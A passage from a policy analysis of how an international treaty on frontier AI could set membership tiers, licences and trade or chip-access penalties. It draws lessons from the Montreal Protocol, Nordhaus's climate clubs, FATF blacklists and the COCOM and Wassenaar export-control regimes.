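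**A future date.** The agreement licenses every state that has a frontier system by 1 January 2029, when the cap takes effect. State F is on course to miss that date by a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, State F would need three times as much compute to reach the frontier level a year sooner. It might manage this if it could buy the chips. Finke cites a gigawatt-scale data centre with a planned build time of 12 months and a completed frontier facility that took about four months.

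If state F meets the deadline, the agreement will have sped up the development it was meant to control. If state F misses the deadline by a month, it is shut out, as it would be under a past date, but has a much larger data centre. Moving the deadline to 2031 would let state F qualify without rushing, but would give any state slightly behind it the same incentive to rush.

Membership tiers could instead depend on a condition reviewed every year. The condition should concern conduct, because requiring possession of a frontier system would always give every state a reason to build one, as would basing votes on compute. An applicant could be required to open all its large sites to inspectors, protect its model weights from theft and pass agreed safety tests before starting a large training run. State F could apply in early 2029 and, if it passed, train its system lawfully in 2030. If it failed,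 it would know what to fix before the next review.

| Rule | Incentive for state F before 2030 | Position of state F in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Past date (1 January 2027) | No reason to hurry | Gives up its system or leaves |
| Future date (1 January 2029) | Triple its compute to qualify | Licensed if it rushed, otherwise shut out |
| Conduct tests, reviewed yearly | Pass the tests | Licensed if it passes, otherwise can reapply |

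Conduct tests are the hardest of these rules to write. Finke finds that more accurate tests are generally harder to verify. Inspectors can measure compute, for example, but it is only a rough guide to danger. No one has yet specified levels of AI capability in a way that would withstand developers' attempts to get around them. Finke also expects companies to work hard to satisfy any condition, whatever its purpose. Members might have to begin with what inspectors can check reliably, such as access to sites and security against theft, and add safety tests as the methods improve.

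Fixing tiers by date still requires a way to tell whether a system had reached the frontier by that date. Governments could argue about this for months, whereas a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. A threshold in FLOP would reduce the argument, provided developers had kept honest records of their training runs.

### Bans, licences and how to end a privilege

A ban on training above a set limit fits the chemical weapons model. Every state accepts the same limit, and those with systems already above it get a timetable for shutting them down. If the founders want to keep existing systems in use, they should set a past cutoff date and apply it to systems rather than to states. For instance, models trained before 1 January 2027 could stay in service, but nobody could train another above the limit. Developers could not rush to finish a model before a date that had passed, and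 no state would gain a lasting right to build more.

Conduct tests suit a licence to continue development because a state that becomes careless can fail them and lose its licence, which a fixed date would not allow. The founders would have to take the same tests as state F.

If the United States and China still insist on a fixed group, a past date is safer than a future one, but the treaty should specify when the privilege ends. Finke recommends a five-year AI agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke warns that developers who expected the limits to expire could spend the time preparing to expand.

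A sunset clause that ended the licences, not the limits, would avoid that problem. When the term ran out, the licensed states would fall under the common cap unless a majority of all parties renewed their privilege. Developers would gain nothing by waiting, and a deadlock would hurt the licensed states most. Under the NPT, by contrast, the five nuclear-weapon states kept their status whatever the parties decided in 1995. A term of two or three years would suit AI better than the NPT's 25, because a well-equipped state might catch up quickly.

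The treaty would also need a promotion clause for states that become capable before the term ends. It could let any party that passed the conduct tests obtain a licence without a treaty amendment. But each promotion would add another frontier developer, much like the spread of nuclear weapons that the NPT's negotiators wanted to prevent. A shared ceiling on the compute used by all licensed states would limit the harm, because state F would take part of the existing allowance instead of adding to it. Existing licence holders would then have a reason to keep state F out, so the inspectorate should decide on its application.

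The United States and China would probably dislike a clause that let other states end the US and Chinese programmes by refusing to renew their licences. They might accept it more readily if both licences had to lapse on the same day, so that neither country could continue while the other stopped.

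## How the Montreal Protocol went from 24 states to all of them

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Montreal Protocol also started with two tiers of members and without China or India, but every state has since joined. The protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans, and halons, which they used in fire extinguishers. Both destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground and cause skin cancer and cataracts.

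### From signature to universal membership

| Date | Members | Event |
|---|---|---|
| September 1987 | 24 states and the European Community sign | Negotiators finish the text in Montreal |
| January 1989 | 29 states and the Community have ratified | The Protocol takes effect |
| June 1990 | 60 parties | A meeting in London agrees on a full phase-out and a fund |
| June 1991 | More than 70 parties | China announces that it will join |
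| 2009 | Every UN member | Ratification becomes universal |
| Today | 198 parties | |

Eight of the first 24 signatories were developing countries, including Mexico, Egypt and Kenya, according to the list in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* describes the Protocol as club-like, with a core of major producers that gradually expanded. But the Protocol was open to any state from the first day, so the founders never controlled who joined.

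By June 1990 the parties made and used over 90% of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). About 100 UN members had still not joined, including China and India, which together had over a third of the world's people. Many of the rest joined in 1992 and 1993. The International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* lists the parties alphabetically, and 14 of the 30 from Papua New Guinea to Spain joined in those two years. South Sudan joined in 2012, soon after independence, and IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Agreement Dashboard* now shows 198 parties, including the European Union.

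The obligations became stricter as the membership grew. The 1987 text froze CFC use at 1986 levels from mid-1989 and cut it by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. In London the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. A two-thirds vote was enough to tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty, and the new limits bound every party without a new round of ratifications.

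### Four devices and their targets

The rule for entry into force reassured the largest consumers. The Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from members that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986, so no large economy had to cut its use while most of the others carried on. The European Community and seven of its member states ratified together on 16 December 1988, about two weeks before the earliest date it could do so.

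Article 4, on trade, put pressure on states that might stay out and on companies that might move to them. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties. They also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of those too. A further clause provided for an import ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, if the parties found a ban feasible.

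The protocol also penalised exports to non-parties. A party's consumption was its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tonnes of a controlled substance and sold 30 to a non-party had a consumption of 70 tonnes before 1993 and 100 tonnes from then on, so those sales now counted towards its own consumption limit.

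The parties could exempt a non-party from the import bans if it submitted data showing that it fully complied with the limits. A similar exemption in an AI agreement would be useful for Taiwan, provided the text covered territories as well as states.

Article 5 let a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kg of these chemicals per person a year delay each cut by ten years, as long as it stayed below that level. This was generous to populous countries. At 0.3 kg per person, China's roughly 1.1 billion people and India's 850 million could together have used about 585,000 tonnes a year. Some developing countries still resented the ceiling. One told the London meeting that its CFC quota had forced it to turn investors away.

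The parties agreed in London in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, mainly to bring in China and India. The Fund pays the extra costs that developing countries incur by complying. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if both countries joined. Britain likewise promised at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. Seven developing countries and seven other parties sat on the committee that ran the Fund, so the donors could not outvote the recipients.

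### Why China, India and South Korea joined

China and India would not accept limits on a cheap technology without help paying for its replacement. Many of their people did not yet own a refrigerator, and richer countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. At the end of the London meeting, China's representative promised to recommend ratification. India's representative said the original text had discriminated against developing countries but that the amended one met many of their concerns.

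China and India had not yet joined the Montreal Protocol in 1990, when a British opposition MP welcomed in Parliament the news that they had "been brought within the Montreal protocol" (Hansard 1990). China announced its accession a year later, and the parties then raised the Fund's budget to $200 million (Hansard 1991). India joined in June 1992.

For China, the evidence that money mattered is fairly strong. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* concludes that access to the Fund was a major reason China ratified the Protocol. Chinese companies have since received more than $1 billion, over a third of the total, according to Dialogue Earth. When the Fund paid for one project at a time, a country could convert some factories while others kept using CFCs. The Fund got much better results in China when it paid for whole sectors to change.

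India cared about technology as well as money. In August 1990 its environment minister told parliament that developed and developing countries had disagreed in London over how to transfer technology and finance it (Rajya Sabha 1990). The amended Protocol added an article on technology transfer but did not settle how much each country would receive. India later asked for $250 million to close its CFC production, which the World Bank estimated would cost $179 million. After four years of argument India got $82 million, Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000) reported. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis, argues that developing countries failed to exploit a strong bargaining position in these talks.

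South Korea had a different problem. It was a developing country, but its consumption was too high. OECD figures imply that it used about 23,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons in 1992, or roughly 0.5 kg per person. In London, one developing country outside the Protocol, which UNEP's report does not name, complained that its consumption left it stuck between the rules for rich countries and those for poor ones. South Korea, which attended as a non-party, fits that description.

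Under Article 5, a developing country could also qualify for delayed deadlines if its consumption fell below 0.3 kg per person by January 1999, ten years after the Protocol took effect. South Korea joined in February 1992 with Article 5 status, and by 1997 it was using about 0.2 kg per person. But it acted well before the delayed deadlines, passing a law on these chemicals in January 1992 and banning imports of the two main CFCs that May. Its companies exported refrigerators, cars and electronics, and the OECD noted about a decade later that CFCs made a product unsalable in most export markets. Fear of losing those markets probably mattered more to South Korea than the grace period.

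### Whether states joined because others did

In *Why Cooperate?*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) tested whether one government's decision to ratify the protocol depended on the decisions of others. They used a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no decision from a country's characteristics, and extended it to include other countries' decisions. They rejected free riding as a reason for not ratifying and found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners. Most countries seem to have decided without regard to what others did.

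*Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (Wagner 2016) looked instead at when each country ratified. In Wagner's model, governments decide in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership rises over time. Each new member can speed up the treaty's growth by making joining more attractive to the rest, or slow it by making it more attractive to stay out and enjoy the benefits. Wagner estimated the direction and strength of this effect from the ratification dates, then simulated what might have caused it. According to the summary in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023), Wagner found that the trade measures promoted full participation.

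The first study weakens the case that the trade bans led countries to join, since a ban should hurt a country most when its biggest customers are members. But comparing only whether countries joined could miss the bans' effect if most governments intended to join eventually and the bans only made them join sooner. The dates when countries joined can reveal that effect, but the Fund began paying at about the same time as the bans took hold, so governments that were each responding to the money would also have joined close together.

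Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, apply a similar model to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020 and allow countries to leave as well as join. Their simulations illustrate how rules that make joining more attractive with each new member can speed up full participation. The histories of China and South Korea suggest that the Montreal Protocol had two such pressures, with money mattering more to China and export markets mattering more to South Korea.

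### Was the problem simply easy?

Some writers attribute the Montreal Protocol's success to the problem it addressed rather than to its participation terms. A few countries made nearly all CFCs, so a small group could control most of the supply. This helps explain why the Protocol worked with 29 states, but not why the other countries joined.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein stresses self-interest. Cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had done so, because the benefits to Americans exceeded the cost. The country had already legislated against most CFC spray cans in 1977, ten years before the Protocol. Self-interest explains American leadership well, but it does not explain China and India, which refused to join until other countries offered to pay.

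Negotiators in Montreal accepted the first limits before the science was certain. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 but did not firmly attribute it to CFCs until March 1988, six months after the signing. Mexico became the first state to ratify at the end of that month, so the clearer science may have helped with ratification and with the phase-out agreed in 1990.

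Research on CFC substitutes grew after the Montreal Protocol, which is evidence against the most common explanation for its success, that companies already had substitutes. Dugoua counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes and compared them with documents on other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Few patents on the substitutes appeared before 1987, and their number was not rising. After the Protocol, patents rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group, and articles by about 500%. A second method gave smaller increases, of 135% and 180%.

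Patents on CFC substitutes rose gradually rather than surging in 1987 and 1988, when the Protocol made substitutes valuable, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished ones. Chemists had known most of the molecules for decades, but manufacturers had stopped work on them around 1981 because they expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. The Protocol made them worth developing by limiting the cheaper CFCs that every competitor sold.

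Dugoua concludes that modest but binding limits led companies to innovate, which lowered the expected cost of further cuts and made stricter limits easier to negotiate. This qualifies Barrett's theory that wide agreements form only when there is little to gain, because the agreement itself helped lower the cost of cooperating. However, some early cuts were cheap, such as those made through recycling or pump sprays, and a treaty with no easy first step might never have reached stricter limits.

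### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

Frontier AI also has very few producers, and even fewer suppliers of the chips they need. But copying the Protocol's threshold for entry into force would not ensure that both main developers ratify. The United States has about 72% of recent AI compute and China has 10%, so the United States and ten other states could meet a two-thirds threshold and a minimum of 11 ratifications without China. Only a threshold above 90% would make China's ratification necessary, and states with a little over half of the remaining 18% could then block the treaty too. It would be simpler for the clause to require ratification by the United States and China by name.

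The biggest difference between CFCs and frontier AI is that CFC producers could sell a replacement. Under the Protocol, a company that gave up CFCs could supply the new chemicals to the same refrigerator makers, often at a higher price. A developer barred from training a more capable system could still sell services built on its existing models, and a chipmaker could sell processors with built-in monitoring. But neither would replace the income or military advantage that companies and governments expect from the next generation of systems, so they would have much more reason to resist a limit than the chemical companies did.

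Innovation would also weaken an AI limit, whereas research on CFC substitutes made the Protocol cheaper to obey. As training methods improve, members of an AI agreement would have to keep tightening a compute limit just to hold capability at the same level. The Protocol's parties tightened their limits in London to protect more ozone. The Protocol's rule for tightening limits by a binding vote is therefore especially worth copying, if the United States and China would accept it.

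The evidence of danger is also weaker for AI. Instruments can measure the ozone layer, but there is no equivalent for measuring how close developers are to losing control of an AI system. Restraint is less clearly in America's interest, too. Cutting CFCs without other countries still protected Americans from some ultraviolet light, while stopping AI development without them might only give China the lead.

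An AI agreement cannot rely on growing as slowly as the Protocol did. China joined nearly four years after the signing and India nearly five. Ozone loss depends on the total amount of CFCs released, so their late entry did limited harm while their consumption was low. A ten-year delay for a country close to the frontier would leave it free to build the system the agreement was meant to prevent. Most other states would not need a delay, because they have no plans for training runs near the limit.

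A fund could still help countries that smugglers might use to resell chips, since some lack the staff to inspect cargo or check buyers. That work would cost little compared with the value of the chips. Payment should depend on results across the whole country, as it did in China under the Montreal Protocol, because a government could otherwise be paid for guarding one port while smugglers used another. A fund probably wouldn't sway China on AI, since the $1 billion that its companies received over decades under the protocol is less than a single large AI data centre now costs.

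## Using trade penalties to bring in non-members

If members cannot pay a state enough to join, they can penalize it for staying out, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade bans. An outsider must lose more from the penalty than it would from joining, or it will accept the penalty. The penalty must also do members little enough harm that they would impose it, because a government that expects them to back down will ignore the threat.

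In the 20-state game described earlier, joining leaves an outsider 2.5 worse off, and the agreement stops at four members. Suppose each member can impose a penalty of 0.2 on every outsider without any loss to itself. With four members, the penalties total 0.8, and nobody else joins. The penalties outweigh the loss from joining only once there are 13 members, when they total 2.6 and the other seven states do better by joining. Once all 20 are in, a state that left would gain 2.5 but lose 3.8 in penalties, so it stays.

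### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed using a trade penalty to bring countries into an agreement on carbon dioxide. Members would promise a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and combined four target carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 per tonne) with tariffs from 0% to 10%.

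In one example, the other rich countries have joined at a target of $25 and the United States is deciding whether to follow. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on outsiders | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States does better by staying out and letting others cut their emissions. With the tariff, it does better by joining, mainly because as a member it would gain $36.7 billion from taxing the remaining outsiders. That gain would disappear if everyone joined, and only the fear of paying the tariff would then keep members in.

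In the full set of results, no region joins without a tariff. With a target carbon price of $25, a tariff of 2% or 3% is enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieves over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, the club breaks down. Even a 10% tariff does not bring in every region, and at medium tariffs the average carbon price is lower than with a $50 target. The cost of joining rises steeply with the target, but the penalty for staying out does not. A penalty large enough to get states to report AI incidents could likewise be far too small to get them to accept a limit on training.

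Nordhaus's tariffs are also unusually easy to impose, because small tariffs benefit the countries that levy them. Foreign sellers lower their prices to keep customers, and the importing government collects the revenue. Nordhaus contrasts this with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which raise Europe's own energy prices. Refusing to sell chips is more like the energy sanctions, because the members' own companies lose customers.

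### Retaliation

The club model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and Nordhaus would amend trade law to forbid retaliation. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) dropped that assumption in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* In their model of 19 countries and regions, outsiders retaliate with the tariffs that suit them best. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join, for each of three groups of founders.

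| Founders | Highest price all would accept, per tonne | Cut in global emissions | Share of the best possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

The club therefore survives retaliation, but how much it can demand depends on who founds it. It also grows in stages. If the EU and the United States found it, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join because they trade heavily with the founders. China joins only in the fifth round and India in the sixth, when most of their customers are already members.

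Others are less optimistic about retaliation. Hagen and Schneider, in a 2021 study of trade sanctions and climate coalitions, found that when outsiders retaliate, sanctions help only if the club is already large and includes both Europe and the United States. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's EU-only club may avoid this problem because they lowered its target until every country would accept it. Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, concludes that the best club would use a 50% tariff and still leave out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, fossil fuel exporters that would lose too much by joining. A state that expects to build frontier AI could also lose too much by joining an AI club.

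### Early evidence from the EU's carbon border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which began charging importers in early 2026, is the closest real test. It puts a carbon price on imports such as steel and cement, and deducts any carbon price the producer has paid at home. If the EU charge is €80 a tonne and the exporting country introduces a price of €50, the EU collects only €30. The exporter pays the same total, but its own government keeps most of the money.

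*Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, uses data on 163 countries from 2014 to 2025 to examine responses to the EU's carbon border charge. It finds that countries selling more of the affected goods to the EU have announced more carbon-pricing policies since 2019, when the European Commission previewed the charge. Each additional percentage point of exposure raised the probability of adopting such a policy by about 2%.

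The data end before the EU collected any money, so they show only how governments reacted to the prospect of a charge. The policies they announced may also turn out to be weak. The response came mainly from richer countries, and Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) suggests that poorer ones lacked the administrative and fiscal capacity to respond. An AI penalty would have the same fault if it penalised states that wanted to comply but had no staff to inspect a data centre.

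Even so, the EU's deduction seems to matter because it gives foreign governments a reason to change their policies. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate that border taxes alone, when countries do not use them as a threat to make others cooperate, would achieve only 3.4% of the emissions cut that worldwide cooperation could add. Such taxes miss goods that never cross a border and give foreign governments little reason to change their policies.

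The charge has also provoked opposition. The World Trade Organization set up a panel on 25 September 2026 to hear Russia's complaint against it, according to Garg's *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (2026). India reserved the right to take part as a third party, according to Business Standard's *India reserves third-party rights in Russia-EU CBAM trade dispute in WTO* (2026). In November, Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) warned that the dispute could go further.

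### Blacklists and the banks

Governments do not always have to impose the penalty themselves. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, cannot fine anyone. In June 2000 it listed 15 jurisdictions as "non-cooperative", including Russia, Israel, Panama, the Philippines and the Cayman Islands, and in 2001 it added eight more. Within a year, four of the original 15 had done enough to get off the list. Russia left it in 2002 and joined the task force in 2003. By October 2006 the list was empty, and the FATF had called for formal countermeasures against only three of the 23: Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar.

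In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), the political scientist Julia Morse explains why the FATF's later lists were effective. Banks elsewhere treat customers in a listed country as riskier, so they demand more checks, charge more or end the relationship. The country's own banks then press their government to change the law. Morse found that listed states criminalized terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted states, and that the pressure was greatest on countries that depended heavily on international finance. The FATF first called for countermeasures against North Korea in 2011, but they had little effect because the country had few banking ties left to lose.

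There is some evidence that tax havens changed their practices as well as their laws. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms to set up anonymous companies. Firms in tax havens followed the rules on checking customers' identities more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States. The havens had faced the threat of blacklisting, while the governments that ran the list were at little risk of being put on it.

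A list of states that fail AI standards would work only if private companies acted on it, as banks do. Cloud companies, insurers and investors might avoid building large data centres in a listed state, particularly if they expected chip deliveries to stop. But a government that paid for its own data centres could ignore these companies.

### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization modelled partly on the FATF. It would certify states rather than companies, confirming that each state has adopted agreed standards and can enforce them. National regulators would deal with the laboratories, so governments might be less afraid of foreign inspectors stealing secrets.

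Members would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states and refuse to sell those states chips and other inputs. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if its government does not meet international safety standards.

The strongest version of the proposal makes both bans a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading with an outsider would lose its own certificate. Punishment would then be the default, and members would have to agree to withhold it. Usually members have to agree to impose it, and each would prefer that the others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one key market left, others could follow in turn, leaving only a weaker, voluntary version.

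The import ban would be hard to enforce, because a customs officer cannot see which AI system helped design a car. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so a government could move its most advanced project into its defence ministry and keep its certificate. The chip ban is easier to apply, since chips are physical goods made in a few factories.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. Belfield models the agreement on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports depend on inspection.

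The plan has four phases. Members first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies. They then audit suppliers, and later require security features on the chips themselves. They withhold chips from states outside the system only in the last phase. The rules would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips, and the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could run the system on their own.

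Belfield argues that outsiders could not escape a cut-off by stockpiling chips, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. That is true while frontier AI keeps advancing, but if members froze their training, an outsider could eventually reach their level with old chips. Members would need to limit large chip purchases before announcing the cut-off, or outsiders would rush to buy.

Belfield accepts other objections, including smuggling and resentment of a system that, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, divides states. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips, might object most. China might see the plan as hostile, but Belfield replies that existing controls already shut China out and that this agreement would at least give it a way back.

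### What the United States does with chip access now

American policy already uses access to chips as an incentive, but has changed direction several times:

- **October 2022:** The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. A year later it covers more chips and requires licences for more than 40 other countries.
- **January 2025:** The Biden administration publishes a rule that gives 18 allies nearly free access and caps most other countries at about 50,000 advanced chips each. A government could double its cap by agreeing to American terms on export controls and security.
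- **May 2025:** The Trump administration drops the rule two days before companies have to comply, and turns to deals with individual countries.
- **November 2025:** The department allows G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, under security and reporting conditions.
- **December 2025:** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% share for the US government.
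- **November 2026:** The department tightens the controls on China again, including on chips it rents abroad.

The conditions for the Gulf companies concern security and do not require either government to limit AI development. Once a state has its chips, the United States can no longer use them to persuade it to join an agreement. Future deals should therefore spread deliveries over several years and make the later ones depend on the state joining any agreement that the United States has joined by then.

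### One state's calculation

Suppose state G buys computing power equal to 50,000 H100 chips a year. Joining would cost it $600 million a year: $100 million for regulators and inspections, and $500 million in expected income from a frontier project it would have to give up. Staying out would cost it $1 billion a year in lost value from chips and $500 million a year from losing access to members' best models. Joining would therefore leave it $900 million a year better off than staying out.

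A rival supplier reduces that gain. If it replaces a share *s* of what G would lose, G joins only if (1 − *s*) × 1,500 is more than 600, so *s* must be below 60%. The table shows chips and models separately, in millions of dollars a year.

| Situation | Chip value lost | Model value lost | Total loss outside | Cost of joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival supplier | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 600 | Join |
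| Open-weight models replace 80% of model value | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 600 | Join |
| The same, and a rival replaces 40% of chip value | 600 | 100 | 700 | 600 | Join |
| The same, and a rival replaces 60% of chip value | 400 | 100 | 500 | 600 | Stay out |
| No rival, but the frontier project is worth $2 billion | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 2,100 | Stay out |

Denying access to models is the weaker threat, because anyone can download open-weight models that are only months behind. Chips are harder to replace, but a rival supplier could make the penalty ineffective for one buyer without matching Nvidia. If value is proportional to computing power, replacing 60% of G's chips would take the equivalent of 30,000 H100s, about 3% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Ten such states would need about a third of Huawei's output, which China would be reluctant to spare while its own developers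 are short of chips. If China were a founding member, non-members would mostly lose this alternative supply.

In the last row, the penalty fails against the kind of state that members most need to restrain. The calculation is slightly too pessimistic because losing access to chips would also damage G's project, unless G had already stockpiled enough.

The penalty's cost to members depends on the chip market. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell G's share to someone else, so refusing to sell to G costs almost nothing. In a glut, Nvidia would lose the sale and lobby for an exemption. Members should therefore write the penalty into their laws while demand is high.

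### Guaranteed access as a reward

If a rival makes staying outside more attractive than joining, a reward for joining can make up the difference. In the fourth row, G is $100 million better off outside. It would join if members guaranteed its chip supply and it valued that security at $200 million a year.

Cash rewards are expensive because members must pay every state that joins, including those that would have joined anyway, whereas a threat that works never has to be carried out. A guaranteed supply of chips is cheaper than cash because members would mostly be promising to sell chips they wanted to sell anyway, and would lose out only in a shortage. It is also less likely than a trade penalty to provoke retaliation. But the guarantee is worth little if outsiders can buy the same chips just as easily, so members would also have to restrict sales to outsiders in some way.

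G would also have to believe the promise. The January 2025 rule lasted only four months, and in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its newest models even for citizens of allied countries. A treaty could make the promise more credible by forbidding members to withhold chips from a certified state unless the inspectorate had found a violation. The chips would have to go to monitored data centres, or they would add to the compute that the agreement is meant to control.

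The same rule should govern how a penalty ends. A state has a reason to comply, even after years of exclusion, if passing inspection automatically restores its access. But if members can keep adding demands, such as leaving a rival organisation, the state may decide that compliance will never be enough and invest in a rival's chips instead.

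## Admitting rivals: lessons from export-control groups

Admitting a rival chip supplier to an AI agreement would stop it from selling to outsiders, but the rival could then block any decision that required consensus. Governments have faced this choice since the 1940s in export-control groups, whose members coordinate limits on selling sensitive goods and technology.

### COCOM, a group formed against a rival

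The United States and its Western European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) in 1949–50 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and, soon afterwards, from China. Members kept common lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto another's sale of a listed item to a target country. The United States pressed hardest for restrictions, while France, Britain and West Germany often cared more about sales. Despite the veto, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers in the early 1980s.

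When the Soviet Union broke up, COCOM lost its main target. Its 17 members agreed in November 1993 to end it, and it closed on 31 March 1994, according to the official history of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* explains that members had already moved to "national discretion" in January 1994. Each government then decided for itself what to export, and none could veto another's sale.

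### The Wassenaar Arrangement, with Russia inside

The Clinton administration wanted COCOM's successor to include the countries COCOM had targeted. Western governments also wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Negotiators from 28 countries agreed to establish the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 1995. By its own count, it had 33 co-founders, including Russia, at its final approval in July 1996.

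Members agree by consensus on a list of conventional arms and a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member then licenses exports under its own laws. Russia can therefore block additions to either list, though the United States can still refuse a sale on its own.

The loss of COCOM's veto over exports soon affected sales to China. In the mid to late 1990s the United States refused nearly half of the licence applications to sell machine tools there, while European governments approved almost all of theirs, according to American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure*. China got the tools it wanted and American manufacturers lost the business. The complaint comes from the American industry's trade press, and the two sets of applications may have covered different machines, but it illustrates how little a strict member achieves when other members will sell.

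COCOM's members gave up the veto two years before Russia helped to found the new group, so admitting Russia did not directly cause its loss. But the plan to include Russia made the veto hard to restore, since no Western government would have let Moscow block its exports.

In return for membership, Russia accepted the Wassenaar Arrangement's common control lists and agreed to report some of its arms sales. It also promised the United States in 1995 that it would sign no new arms contracts with Iran, which cleared the way for it to join. Russia dropped that promise in 2000 but remained a member. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel apply similar controls without being members.

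China has never been a member. In the mid-1990s it was selling arms to Iran, had made no promise like Russia's and had not yet passed most of its export-control laws, so the founders had little reason to invite it. China also objected to small supplier groups as discriminatory. These are probably the main reasons China stayed out, though it is hard to tell which mattered more.

### Russia's veto since 2022

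Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto to block updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The process is slow even without a determined opponent, and CSIS reports that adding a technology can take up to three years. The other members cannot remove Russia, because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and any such decision would need the consent of all 42 members, including Russia.

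Many members have instead adopted the blocked controls on their own. In 2024 France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain, Japan and Norway, among others, introduced national controls on technologies such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. That September the US Commerce Department added similar items to its own list, with an exception that lets exporters send an item without an individual licence to partner countries that have equivalent controls on it. CSIS counted eleven countries that had introduced or announced such controls and 24 technologies covered by the exception, although not every country qualified for every technology.

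This rewards governments for matching American rules without requiring them to sign anything. It also takes Russia out of the decision. But separate national lists can differ in wording and coverage, and a trader can look for a country whose list has a gap. This was a particular problem inside the European Union, where goods move freely between member states, so a company could send an item from a state that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. In November 2025 the EU published a common list that included items its members supported but the export-control groups could not agree on unanimously, according to *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, from the University of Liège's European Studies Unit.

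Parallel controls still depend on each government choosing to take part. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls and that nearly 150 have weak oversight.

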